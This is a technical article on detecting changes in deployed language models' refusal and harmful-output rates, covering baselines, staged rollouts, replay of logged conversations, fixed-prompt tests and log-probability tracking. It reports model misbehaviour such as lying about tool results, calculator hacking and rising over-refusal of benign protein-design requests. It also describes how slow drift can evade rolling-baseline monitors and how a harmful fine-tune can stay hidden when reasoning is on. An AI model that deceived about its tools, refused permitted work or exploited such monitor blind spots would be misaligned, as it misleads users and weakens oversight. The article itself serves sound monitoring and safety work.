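With weekly updates, the test would miss most jumps smaller than about 40 refusals a day. For harmful outputs, even with updates two weeks apart, the smallest jump it can detect is 30 per 100,000, which is more than the rate itself, 20 per 100,000.

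Leaving out the slopes is safe only if the rate is flat between updates. If refusals were already rising by one a day, the average for the 14 days after an update would be 14 refusals higher than for the 14 days before it. A regression without slopes would count that whole increase as an effect of the update. *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies* adds that the method usually needs a correction for autocorrelation. As shown earlier, autocorrelation is hard to estimate from short segments.

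The effects of updates are harder to separate when the updates happen close together. If engineers replace the weights and loosen a filter on the same day, the two updates have identical terms in the regression, and later data cannot separate their effects. If the filter changes a day after the weights, the estimated effect of the weights depends almost entirely on data from that one day. In that case, the smallest detectable jump is about 0.4 points, even if the regression omits the slopes.

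Major releases can also follow one another quickly. The GPT-5.1 logs that Williams and colleagues used run from 12 November to 9 December 2025, which is 28 days, or one full window. The GPT-5.2 logs begin two days later.

### Small steps that add up

Suppose the invented operator tests every update by comparing the refusal rate in the 14 days before it with the rate in the 14 days after it, and investigates if they differ by more than three standard errors. The standard error of the difference is

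$$0.14\sqrt{\frac{1}{14}+\frac{1}{14}} = 0.053 \text{ percentage points}.$$

An update that adds 0.05 percentage points to the refusal rate therefore changes it by just under one standard error, and the test detects the change about 2% of the time. If ten such updates are far enough apart that their comparisons don't overlap, there is an 82% chance that the test misses all of them. By then the refusal rate has risen from 2% to 2.5%, or from 200 to 250 refusals a day.

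A comparison with the original 14 days clearly shows this half-point change, which is about nine standard errors. That comparison already has about a 75% chance of raising an alarm after the fourth of the ten updates.

Harassment followed a similar pattern in OpenAI's figures. In production, Williams and colleagues found 32.0 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5, 70.4 for GPT-5.1, 56.0 for GPT-5.2 and 63.4 for GPT-5.4. The rate for GPT-5.4 is only 13% higher than the rate for GPT-5.2, but about twice the rate for GPT-5. The users and the season had also changed, so the models may not have caused the doubling, but someone who compared GPT-5.4 only with GPT-5.2 would see no reason to look for a cause.

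Drug regulators use the term *bio-creep* for the gradual decline that can occur when each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same problem for diagnostic software that its maker keeps updating. An update passed if it was better on sensitivity or specificity and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other. In one simulation, each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between the two, so every two consecutive updates made the software worse on both. A test that compared each update only with the last approved version consistently approved these updates.

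Comparing each proposed version with the latest approved one sometimes works better than comparing it with the original. In another simulation, the proposed versions first improved and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The policy that compared them with the latest approved version had the best average performance. The policy that compared them with the original did worst, about as badly as approving everything, because a version could lose all the earlier gains and still be approved.

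The same can happen with a safety metric. If an update cuts the invented service's harmful-output rate from 20 to 10 per 100,000 but the baseline stays at 20, the rate can return to 20 without triggering an alarm.

Feng and colleagues propose requiring each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved before it. They also limit the expected number of bad approvals within a moving time window. Each test uses part of an error allowance, which becomes available again when the test leaves the window. This prevented the creep in their simulations. However, the guarantees assume a constant population of patients. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) similarly criticizes such procedures in general for controlling errors only if the data are independent and identically distributed over the whole period.

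The maker of a diagnostic program can also run every old version on each new patient's data, whereas a chat service's production logs contain only the response the user received.

### Fixed, rolling and reset baselines

A *rolling baseline* always uses the most recent stretch of data. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, compare it with a fixed one. Their charts raise an alarm when today's value $S_t$ is too far from the average of the baseline period:

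$$\left|S_t-\hat\mu_t\right| > k\,\hat\sigma_t.$$

Here $\hat\mu_t$ and $\hat\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation over the baseline, and $k$ sets the sensitivity. The mean and standard deviation come from an initial period and never change if the baseline is fixed, but come from the previous $w$ observations if it is rolling.

The experiment simulated five agents, built on the language model GPT-4o-mini, that asked one another questions and remembered the answers. The correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed from time to time, so the agents had to keep learning. A single number summarised the whole group's behaviour at each step. With a baseline fixed at steps 100 to 300, this number drifted outside the chart's limits as the agents learned, causing repeated false alarms. With a rolling baseline of 200 steps, it mostly stayed within those limits.

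Helm and colleagues then made one agent give a meaningless stock answer to a growing share of its questions, up to 75%. When the change took 10 steps, the rolling chart raised several alarms in a row. When it took 800 steps, the chart's limits moved with the group's behaviour and the chart largely failed to detect the change, although the other agents' answers became steadily less accurate.

A rolling baseline absorbs change, as the sliding window in the slope test does. Once all the data in the baseline comes from after a lasting shift, the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate. Helm and colleagues note that a CUSUM with a rolling reference has the same weakness. They prove that, under certain conditions, an attacker who moves slowly enough can always do some damage, up to a limit, without being detected by a rolling chart. They conjecture that no monitor can both accept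 all legitimate change and catch every attacker.

The proof assumes independent observations from a constant distribution, and Helm and colleagues acknowledge that even their simulation doesn't meet this assumption. The simulation, in which a handful of agents question one another, also differs greatly from a chat service's logs. But a baseline that absorbs change works the same way mathematically in both settings, and a company can produce the same slow shift without an attacker, by accident, through a long series of small updates.

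At the invented service, a rolling baseline could adjust to even a large jump within days. Suppose refusals jump from 200 to 265 a day, and the chart uses the mean and standard deviation of the previous 28 days with $k=3$. On the first day, the upper limit is about 242, and the chance of an alarm is about 92%. The high counts then enter the baseline and raise both its mean and its standard deviation. The limit rises to about 258 on the second day and 271 on the third, when an alarm is less likely than not. If the chart instead calculates the standard deviation from the sampling formula, the limit rises more slowly, and the typical count stays above it for about nine days.

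A third option is to reset the baseline after each update, which suits detecting changes within a single version. But the new baseline then includes any effects of the update, so later comparisons against it won't reveal them. The operator also has no baseline until enough data have arrived. Two weeks of data from the invented service contain about 28 harmful turns, so a baseline for harmful outputs built from them would have a relative standard error of 19%.

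The table compares the three kinds of baseline for changes in the refusal rate.

| What has happened | Fixed original baseline | Rolling baseline | Reset after each update |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update added 0.65 points two months ago | Alarm | No alarm now, but probably one at the time | No alarm |
| Ten updates added 0.05 points each | Alarm | Usually no alarm | No alarm |
| An update removed 0.5 points, and ten later ones put it back | No alarm now | Usually no alarm for the slow return | No alarm |
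| The rate rose by 0.5 points within a week, with no update | Alarm | Alarm at the time | Alarm |
| Users' requests changed for good last year, but the model did not | Alarm that never stops | No alarm now | No alarm |

Seasonal variation also affects comparisons with a fixed baseline. If the refusal rate swings by 0.2 points either side of its yearly average, as in an earlier example, a baseline taken from the lowest weeks differs from the highest weeks by 0.4 points. That difference is about seven standard errors, even with no lasting change in the refusal rate.

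The operator can compare today's rate with the original period to find accumulated change, with the previous version to judge the latest update, and with the current version's first weeks to find drift since the update. Comparing it with the best rate so far would catch the slow loss of an improvement. Each extra comparison adds false alarms, so the thresholds need to be a little higher. Only alarms based on the original baseline should require a written reason to close. Without that requirement, people will be tempted to reset the baseline whenever it becomes inconvenient.

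### Comparing versions on the same days

All these baselines compare different days, so a difference could be due to the update or to anything else that happened at the same time. A *randomised staged rollout*, a form of the experiment described earlier, avoids this problem. The company gives the new version to a random share of accounts, say 5%, compares them with the remaining accounts on the same days, and increases the share in stages if nothing looks wrong.

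Suppose the invented operator samples 10,000 turns a day from each version for two weeks. The difference in refusal rates has a standard error of 0.053 points, the same as for the before-and-after comparison when the only noise is sampling error. If each day also has its own random shock of 0.2 points, the before-and-after standard error grows to 0.09. If each shock lasts a whole week, it grows to 0.21. The standard error of the staged comparison stays at about 0.053, as long as the shocks have the same effect on both versions. (They may not. If the new version is stricter about medicine, a drug recall will widen the gap for a few days.)

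Randomisation removes the shared shocks, but small effects still take a long time to detect. Detecting an increase of 0.05 points with 80% power would take about 1.2 million turns from each version, or four months at this rate of sampling. Detecting a doubling of the harmful-output rate would take about 12 days. Both figures assume independent turns and a perfect judge.

Small groups are also vulnerable to unusually active accounts. One percent of accounts at a service with 10 million turns a day would normally produce about 100,000 turns a day. If the customer whose script sends 200,000 requests a day is assigned to that group, the script supplies two-thirds of the group's traffic. The earlier remedies for busy accounts apply too.

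A staged rollout can also create a false difference between versions. Suppose two versions behave identically, each refusing 2.10% of requests on weekdays and 1.57% at weekends, and total traffic is the same every day. The new version gets 5% of traffic on Friday and 50% on Saturday. Over the two days together, it refuses 1.62% of requests and the old version refuses 1.92%, because most of the new version's requests came on Saturday. Calculating the difference within each day and then averaging the daily differences avoids this error.

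A staged rollout that starts with employees or paying customers isn't randomised. Those people probably ask for different things from everyone else, so the comparison needs a random group from the same population kept on the old version.

Even a properly randomised rollout measures only the effect up to that point. In the earlier example of users who gradually gave up asking sensitive questions, the gap between the groups would be one percentage point at first, half a point after a week and less than a tenth of a point after four weeks. A one-week rollout would therefore mispredict the overall rate, though it would correctly predict how strictly the model treats a given request. If the model is updated again after two weeks, the long-run gap may never be observable.

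Early in a staged rollout, the harmful-output rate may also underestimate the rate after full release. People who look for jailbreaks have little reason to study a version that only 5% of accounts can reach. Once everyone has it, they have more reason to search and more ways to share what they find.

To measure accumulated change, the company can keep a small random group of users on the original version through several updates. Comparing version 10 with version 1 on the same days would measure the combined effect of all nine updates. However, those users would miss every improvement, including safety fixes, which may be unacceptable for more than a few months.

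### Replaying logged conversations

Replay compares versions without exposing users to the new one. OpenAI calls its method *deployment simulation*, and Williams and colleagues describe it in five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent traffic. Keep the conversation up to each message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model, the candidate for release, write the next response.
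3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Add any important ones to the list, fix the judge's instructions for every category, and calculate the rates. These are the forecasts.
5. After release, run the same judge on real traffic and compare.

In the notation used earlier, this estimates the new model's rates on the old model's mix of requests:

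$$R_{\text{replay}} = \sum_k w_{k,\text{old}}\,r_{k,\text{new}}.$$

Replay would forecast a refusal rate of 2.95% for the users who gave up asking sensitive questions, but the actual rate would settle near 2%. Replay can't show how people will react because it produces only one response, which no user reads. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns but found no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments.

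Replay has a statistical advantage over a rollout for testing an update because both versions can answer the same requests. Suppose the old version refuses 200 of 10,000 logged requests and the new one refuses 205. If both refuse the same 180 requests, 20 were refused only by the old version and 25 only by the new one. Only those 45 disagreements add noise to the comparison. Detecting the increase of 0.05 percentage points would take about 140,000 requests, each replayed with both versions, instead of 1.2 million separate turns from each version. The advantage shrinks if the versions disagree more often, and some disagreement is inevitable because a model's responses are partly random.

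Replay also lets the operator compare today's model with any earlier version it has kept, using today's requests. A chat service can therefore follow Feng and colleagues' rule of testing each update against every approved version.

### How well the forecasts did

Williams and colleagues tested replay on about 1.3 million conversations from four models: the 700,000 with GPT-5.4 mentioned earlier and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. Of the study's 20 categories of misbehaviour, 11 were disallowed or harmful content, such as hate and encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

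The study compared its forecasts with two simpler ones. The *previous-rate* forecast assumes each rate will stay where it was under the last model. The other uses Challenging Prompts, a set of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave, and estimates production rates from the relationship between earlier models' scores on those prompts and their rates in production. This forecast covers only nine of the categories.

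For GPT-5.4, the team preregistered its forecasts and tests, meaning it recorded them publicly before seeing the results. It filed the first version on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts, which became the main ones, on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day.

The team later found two mistakes in the registered figures, both of which had made replay look better by comparison. One made the Challenging Prompts forecast too weak. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, making the previous-rate forecast look worse. The corrections reduced the number of categories in which replay beat Challenging Prompts from eight of nine (p = 0.006) to six (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say that the corrected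 result should not count as a confirmed prediction, because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

Replay predicted the direction of large changes well. Across the three model changes, categories covered by both methods changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay got the direction right in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in seven. Three of the six Challenging Prompts failures were for extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to the prompts, so the test couldn't show any change. Across all tracked categories, replay was right for 84% of changes this large. When smaller changes are included, replay's lead over Challenging Prompts narrows to 20 of 27 cases against 16.

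The forecast rates were also usually close. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 turns.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
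| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Overall, replay failed to beat the assumption that nothing would change. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on the preregistered measure, for which the p-value was 0.66. That measure scores a forecast $p$ against $K$ cases in $N$ turns:

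$$-\frac{1}{N}\bigl[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\bigr].$$

A lower score is better. The study averaged the scores over the categories, but common kinds of misbehaviour affect the average far more than rare ones. Replay's large gain on lying about tools almost exactly offset its large loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking added another large loss. Without fabricated facts, replay would have had the better average. So the result is weak evidence that replay is worse than the previous rate, but it doesn't show that replay is better.

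Williams and colleagues emphasise that replay was more accurate than the previous-rate forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the 9 that changed less. This split favours replay in the first group by construction. The previous-rate forecast predicts no change, so it was wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every category in that group and was bound to be fairly accurate in the others. Operators also cannot use the split to decide where to rely on replay, because nobody knows before release which group a category will belong to. They would do better to treat a large forecast change as a reason to investigate, and to expect that some large changes will be missed.

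The clearest forecasting miss was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. Replay forecast a fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate rose to 35.2, which is 21 times the forecast.

To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. A perfectly realistic replay would match production, so any gap comes from the replay system and not from a change in requests. Most of the largest errors, including this one, came mainly from the replay system. With a perfectly realistic system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the cause was software that generated responses differently from the production system, and they say they have since fixed it.

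Any operator can run the same check by replaying the current model on its own logs before using the replay system to judge a new version. The results show how far the system can be trusted. In this case, the check would have given a warning if the bias was already present for GPT-5.2.

Replay also did well in a retrospective test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automatic search would have found it before release if OpenAI had been using the method then. This is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common, but no other significant new misbehaviour was known from these models' ChatGPT traffic.

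There is also some evidence that replaying conversations doesn't change a model's behaviour by revealing that it is being tested. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

### Variation within and between deployments

The study's most important result for monitoring is that the median variation in rates was larger within a single model's deployment than between adjacent deployments. Above the 75th percentile, however, variation between deployments was larger.

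Taken at face value, this means that a typical before-and-after comparison around a launch mostly measures something other than the launch. A shift that looks like the effect of a new model may be no bigger than the shifts in an ordinary month. Among the largest changes were those in the rate of hateful content, which went from 11.4 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 38.0 with GPT-5.1, then to 17.8 and 39.0 with the next two models. Changes that large after each launch are hard to dismiss as routine variation, though the figures alone can't prove that the models caused them.

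The weekly variation has several possible sources, which the study can't separate. One is that users asked for different things. Another, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge, is that OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings during each deployment. Some of the variation within a deployment may therefore come from updates that were made without a launch or a new model name.

The third source is sampling noise. The study had about 200,000 conversations for roughly 14 weeks of GPT-5, or about 14,000 a week. At GPT-5's rate of 5.6 per 100,000 for unsafe help with self-harm, that is less than one case a week on average. With the study's usual adjustment for zero counts, the estimated rate for a week with two cases is five times the rate for a week with none. Sampling noise affects weekly comparisons more than comparisons between whole deployments. The study excluded weeks with unusually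 small samples, which helps a little, and GPT-5.4, which had only two weeks of data.

What the operator needs to do depends on whether users, small updates or noise cause most of the variation. If users do, the operator needs recent requests and comparisons on the same days. If small updates do, resetting the baseline only at named launches is a mistake, and the operator needs to log the date of every system prompt edit and test each one separately. If it's mostly noise, the operator needs larger samples before worrying about users or updates.

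Replay could help separate the effects of updates from the effects of changing requests. An operator could run one frozen version, with one system prompt, on the requests from each week. Any movement beyond noise would then come from the requests. To isolate the effect of the updates, the operator could run each week's version and system prompt on the requests from a single week. Williams and colleagues did something similar for one pair of models when they ran GPT-5.4 on requests from GPT-5.2's deployment and from its own. Changes in requests caused smaller errors in their test than the unrealistic replay system did, but this doesn't show what caused the weekly movements under a single model.

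Williams and colleagues draw a more practical lesson, which is to replay the most recent requests available. They sampled from a long period to cover more kinds of request and even out seasonal variation, but now think recent traffic may have been the better choice.

### Tools, and conversations anyone can use

Replay is harder when the model takes actions as well as writing text. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send network requests, and the files may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

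OpenAI's solution is to have another language model invent the tools' replies. In a test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, OpenAI gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool replies and read-only network access. A second model then judged which sessions were real and which were simulated. When the simulator had none of these aids, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all of them, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it were guessing. But the judge was a version of GPT-5.4, and a better judge might still notice differences.

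OpenAI again used representative traffic to estimate rates of disallowed content before releasing GPT-5.5, according to the model's system card, the safety report published with it. The card also shows that an apparent change after an update can come from the judge. A low score for hateful content came from requests to translate offensive text, and OpenAI's policies allow such translations.

People outside the company can't replay its private logs, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat log with three models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Replaying WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate in 63.9% of cases, only slightly better than chance.

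Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five models and 19 categories and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. This is too imprecise to measure a small change but good enough to distinguish a rare problem from a common one. The replayed conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to its production rate, although none of the original conversations, from 2023 and 2024, could have contained it.

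An outsider can detect updates by replaying the same WildChat requests every month and keeping the same judge. A lasting change in the results must then come from the served model. But because WildChat is old, it covers newer uses poorly. In the six categories most closely connected with agents and tools, Sheahan and Carroll's errors were about 37 times as large as in the others.

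## After an alarm: finding the cause and deciding what to do

Suppose the invented service's refusals jump from 200 to 265 a day and the alarm goes off. The cause could be a logging fault, a changed judge, a changed model or a changed mix of requests. Five checks distinguish these causes, and their order matters because each check relies on the earlier ones. For example, the operator can't test the model with a judge that has changed.

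| Check | If it finds a change | If it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the numbers of turns served, logged, sampled and labelled | The new rate may be an artefact. Repair the data and recalculate it. | The sample still represents the same traffic. |
| 2. Run the judge on its frozen check set | The judge has drifted. Relabel both periods with one version of it. | The judge is the same, though it may make more mistakes on new kinds of response. |
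| 3. Send fixed prompts to the served model | The weights, system prompt, filters or serving software have changed. | The model responds to these prompts as before, but may treat others differently. |
| 4. Split the change into request mix and rates within kinds | Users account for the part due to the mix. | The categories are too broad, or the model has changed where the fixed prompts don't reach. |
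| 5. Have people read flagged turns from before and after | The new cases share a topic, a wording, an account or a feature. | The cause is spread thinly, or the alarm was false. |

The first check is to compare the number of logged turns with the serving software's own request counter, which can end the investigation within minutes. Suppose long answers time out before the software logs them, and a quarter of everyday turns disappear from the logs. Everyday requests rarely lead to refusals, so the refusal rate among the remaining turns rises to 2.44%. The sampler still draws its 10,000 turns, which now include 244 refusals, but the comparison would reveal that the number of logged turns has fallen by 22.5%.

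If the judge alone caused the alarm, the extra error calculated earlier (about one in 150 ordinary answers) would produce about 20 new flags on a frozen set with 3,000 ordinary answers.

Reading the logged turns comes last because it is slow, but a small sample is enough. If 65 of 265 refusals are new, a random sample of 50 from the 265 will include about a dozen new ones. Harmful outputs, however, are so few and potentially so serious that someone should read them in the first hour, while others check the data.

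Finding one cause isn't always enough. If a change in the request mix explains only 20 of the 65 extra refusals, the operator still has to account for the other 45.

### The same prompts, before and after

A fixed-prompt test sends the same requests to two versions of a model, or to one service at two different times. Because the requests are identical, changes in what users ask can't explain any difference in the responses.

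Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, used this method on three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. They wrote 141 prompts about protein design in 47 groups of three. Within a group, the task stays the same and only the target protein changes. The benign version concerns a human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version a toxin or a protein from an organism under still tighter controls. Each model answered every prompt five times, with these refusal rates:

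| Kind of target | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |

As with replay, only the disagreements between two versions matter. McNemar's test counts the attempts that only the later version refused ($n_{01}$) and those that only the earlier one refused ($n_{10}$):

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|n_{01}-n_{10}|-1)^2}{n_{01}+n_{10}}.$$

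If neither version is stricter, disagreements are equally likely to go either way, and the result exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had three disagreements in each direction, which gives a result of 0.17. For 4.6 and 4.7, the counts were 112 and 1, which gives 107.

Five attempts at one prompt are not independent, so the figure of 107 overstates the evidence. But the result holds even if each prompt counts only once. There were 23 prompts that Opus 4.7 usually refused and Opus 4.6 usually answered, and none that showed the reverse. Chance alone would produce a split this one-sided about once in four million tries.

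A change like this could easily go unnoticed in production logs. If questions about benign proteins made up one in 1,000 turns at the invented service, the daily sample would contain ten of them. Refusals among those ten would rise from about three to eight, and an increase of five is only a third of the standard deviation of the daily refusal total.

Of the 23 newly refused prompts, 21 were benign. The gap between the refusal rates for dual-use and benign prompts fell from 67 percentage points to 23, so the newer version distinguished the two less well. (The dual-use prompts also describe legitimate research, so refusing all of them isn't necessarily right either.)

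The comparison can't show which part of the service changed. In the benchmark, 99.8% of refusals by Anthropic's models had the same label, a reference to safety policy. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign of standard refusal messages, possibly from a filter, and attribute their results to Anthropic's whole access path rather than to the model weights alone.

### How far an unchanged model differs from itself

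Models answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so an operator needs to know how large a difference to expect when nothing has changed. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measures this difference with a null test, which compares two independent sets of answers from the same model.

One set of 30 questions, each worded six ways, tested whether a model turns down resources or access beyond what its task needs. A judge marked every answer as aligned or not. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the share marked aligned typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two sets of answers. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. An operator can run the same comparison on any fixed-prompt test before relying on it.

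Kaplan also reports the smallest drift each comparison could detect with 80% power. It was about 3 points for a model that gave the aligned answer 95% of the time, and between 6.5 and 11 points for models whose answers varied more. For a set of 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, so finding no change on a short list of harmful prompts provides little reassurance.

When a comparison detects no change, its equivalence bound is the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. In one case, the estimated change was −0.9 points, with a 95% interval from −3.3 to 1.5. The equivalence bound was roughly ±2.9, so a drift of almost 3 points could have gone unnoticed.

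Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness. The judge contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability, so adding questions would reduce the noise more than improving the judge. The same unmodified model's score also varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, which is a reason to run the old and new versions side by side.

A harmful change to a model may show up only when its reasoning is turned off. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, 75% of it subtly harmful, and compared it with the same model trained only on correct advice. The model trained on harmful advice had a share of aligned answers 1.2 percentage points lower with reasoning on, which is within the noise, and 30.4 points lower with reasoning off. If a service lets customers shorten or disable reasoning, the operator should run the fixed prompts in each reasoning setting. The study covers two small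 models and changes that Kaplan made deliberately, so it doesn't show how often routine updates have such hidden effects.

### A test that stops when the evidence is strong enough

Kaplan's comparisons use a fixed number of questions. The test in Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, is an e-process, the betting method described earlier, so the operator can check it after every prompt. It needs access to both the baseline model and the current one:

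1. Send the next prompt to both models.
2. Score both responses between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. Call the baseline's score $b_t$ and the current model's $b'_t$.
3. Turn each score into a bet with a small neural network $\phi_{t-1}$, trained only on earlier prompts.
4. Multiply the wealth, which starts at 1, by the factor below.
5. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. Otherwise retrain the network and continue.

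$$S_t = \frac{1+\phi_{t-1}(b_t)-\phi_{t-1}(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the operator will ignore. The test measures change as the largest gap that any permitted network can produce between its average output on one model's scores and its average output on the other's. If this gap is at most $\varepsilon$, the numerator's expected value is at most $1+\varepsilon$, which never exceeds $e^\varepsilon$, so the usual limit of $\alpha$ on false alarms applies.

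The network's output must stay between $-q$ and $q$ for some $q$ below one half. With yes-or-no scores, the distance is $2q$ times the difference between the two rates, so a rise in refusals from 2% to 2.65% gives a distance of less than 0.0065.

Richter and colleagues tested the method on toxicity. They fine-tuned three safety-trained models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each along the way. With zero tolerance and $\alpha=5\%$, the test detected nearly 80% of changes within 2,000 prompts, even for the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original. When they compared each original model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%.

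A tolerance of zero is often too strict, because harmless changes also alter the scores. To choose a larger value, Richter and colleagues measured a distance of 0.0038 between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. At that tolerance, the test still detected all five versions they had fine-tuned on tasks unrelated to toxicity. It detected fewer of them as the tolerance approached their true distances. In two cases where the tolerance exceeded the true distance, 3 of 24 tests raised false alarms. This isn't strong evidence against the guarantee, since a true false-alarm rate of 5% would produce three or more about 12% of the time.

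The version furthest from the original was trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences. It was further from the original than any comparison version trained to refuse less. An operator should therefore also test behaviours that an update wasn't meant to change.

Suppose that in every 10,000 logged requests to the invented service, the new version refuses 85 that the old one answered and answers 20 that the old one refused, which gives the net rise of 65. With zero tolerance and the best bet, the wealth reaches 20 after about 1,400 requests, each sent to both versions. The network has to learn that bet, so the test would need more requests in practice, but it could still finish in an afternoon.

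### Detecting any change at all

A much cheaper test ignores behaviour and looks at the probabilities from which the model picks its next token. Some services return the logarithms of these probabilities for the likeliest tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and average each token's log probability over several repeats. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between two periods:

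$$S=\frac{1}{n_{\text{tok}}}\sum_i\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|.$$

In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking one service every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, versus $146 for a method that compares the text of longer responses.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints, each a model as served by a particular company, every hour for more than four months. Log probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, partly because servers process requests in batches of varying size. They therefore flagged a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them affecting models with publicly available weights. None of the companies they contacted confirmed a change; two declined to share details, and two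 didn't reply.

A log-probability test can't show what changed or whether it matters. A software update that alters no noticeable response can set it off. The test is most useful for dating a change. If the log probabilities shift on Monday night and refusals rise on Tuesday, the operator knows to examine Monday night's deployments first. If refusals rise but the log probabilities haven't moved, most changes to the weights are unlikely causes, but a separate filter that acts only on certain requests could still be responsible.

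### What fixed prompts miss

Fixed prompts reveal nothing about requests that they don't contain. If $v_k$ is the share of fixed prompts of kind $k$ and $\Delta r_k$ is the change in the model's rate for that kind, the test measures

$$\sum_k v_k\,\Delta r_k, \qquad\text{while the model's effect on the baseline traffic is}\qquad \sum_k w_k\,\Delta r_k.$$

If a new version handles only one kind of request badly and the test contains no requests of that kind, the first sum is zero. Richter and colleagues likewise warn that their test isn't designed for backdoors and other changes that affect only a few unusual inputs.

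Harm can also increase when the model hasn't changed. Suppose a new jailbreak spreads until 5 in every 10,000 turns at the invented service use it, and 40% of those attempts succeed. The jailbreak then adds 20 harmful outputs per 100,000 turns, which doubles the rate. A fixed-prompt test would correctly show no change in the model, because the weakness already existed before anyone knew how to exploit it.

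Some faults need more than a prompt to trigger them. They may appear only in long conversations, with a certain combination of tools, or when the service remembers earlier chats. Even a set of requests drawn from real traffic is unlikely to contain rare cases. If 20 in every 100,000 requests lead to a harmful response, a random sample of 1,000 has only an 18% chance of including one of them.

The operator needs two sets of prompts. A permanent set keeps results comparable over years, and a set drawn from the latest traffic, replayed on the old and new model versions, covers what users ask now. If neither set shows a change but harmful outputs are rising, the cause is probably a change in the requests, and reading the flagged turns becomes the most important check.

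### When the provider makes the change

Many companies build products on a model that another company serves. If the provider changes the model, these companies may see only a change in their own refusal rate.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model providers disclose about changes to their models. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects a model's behaviour but that the provider does not publicly link to a named version and date. Eight of the nine kept a public changelog, but only four documented changes in the behaviour of existing versions (the score given in the same paragraph of the paper is three), and two flagged changes relevant to safety. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that they were using the system tested in the published safety evaluations.

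A provider can change the model behind a name without changing the name. DeepSeek's changelog shows that "deepseek-chat" referred to a series of different models across ten releases in 19 months. The same model can also behave differently on different hosts. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not.

The study relied on public documents, and one person did the scoring, though a second checked the evidence. It measures what companies disclose, so it doesn't show how often silent updates happen. Abraham and Bucknall also found that the terms of six of the nine providers either restrict benchmarking or contain broader clauses against competing products that might restrict it.

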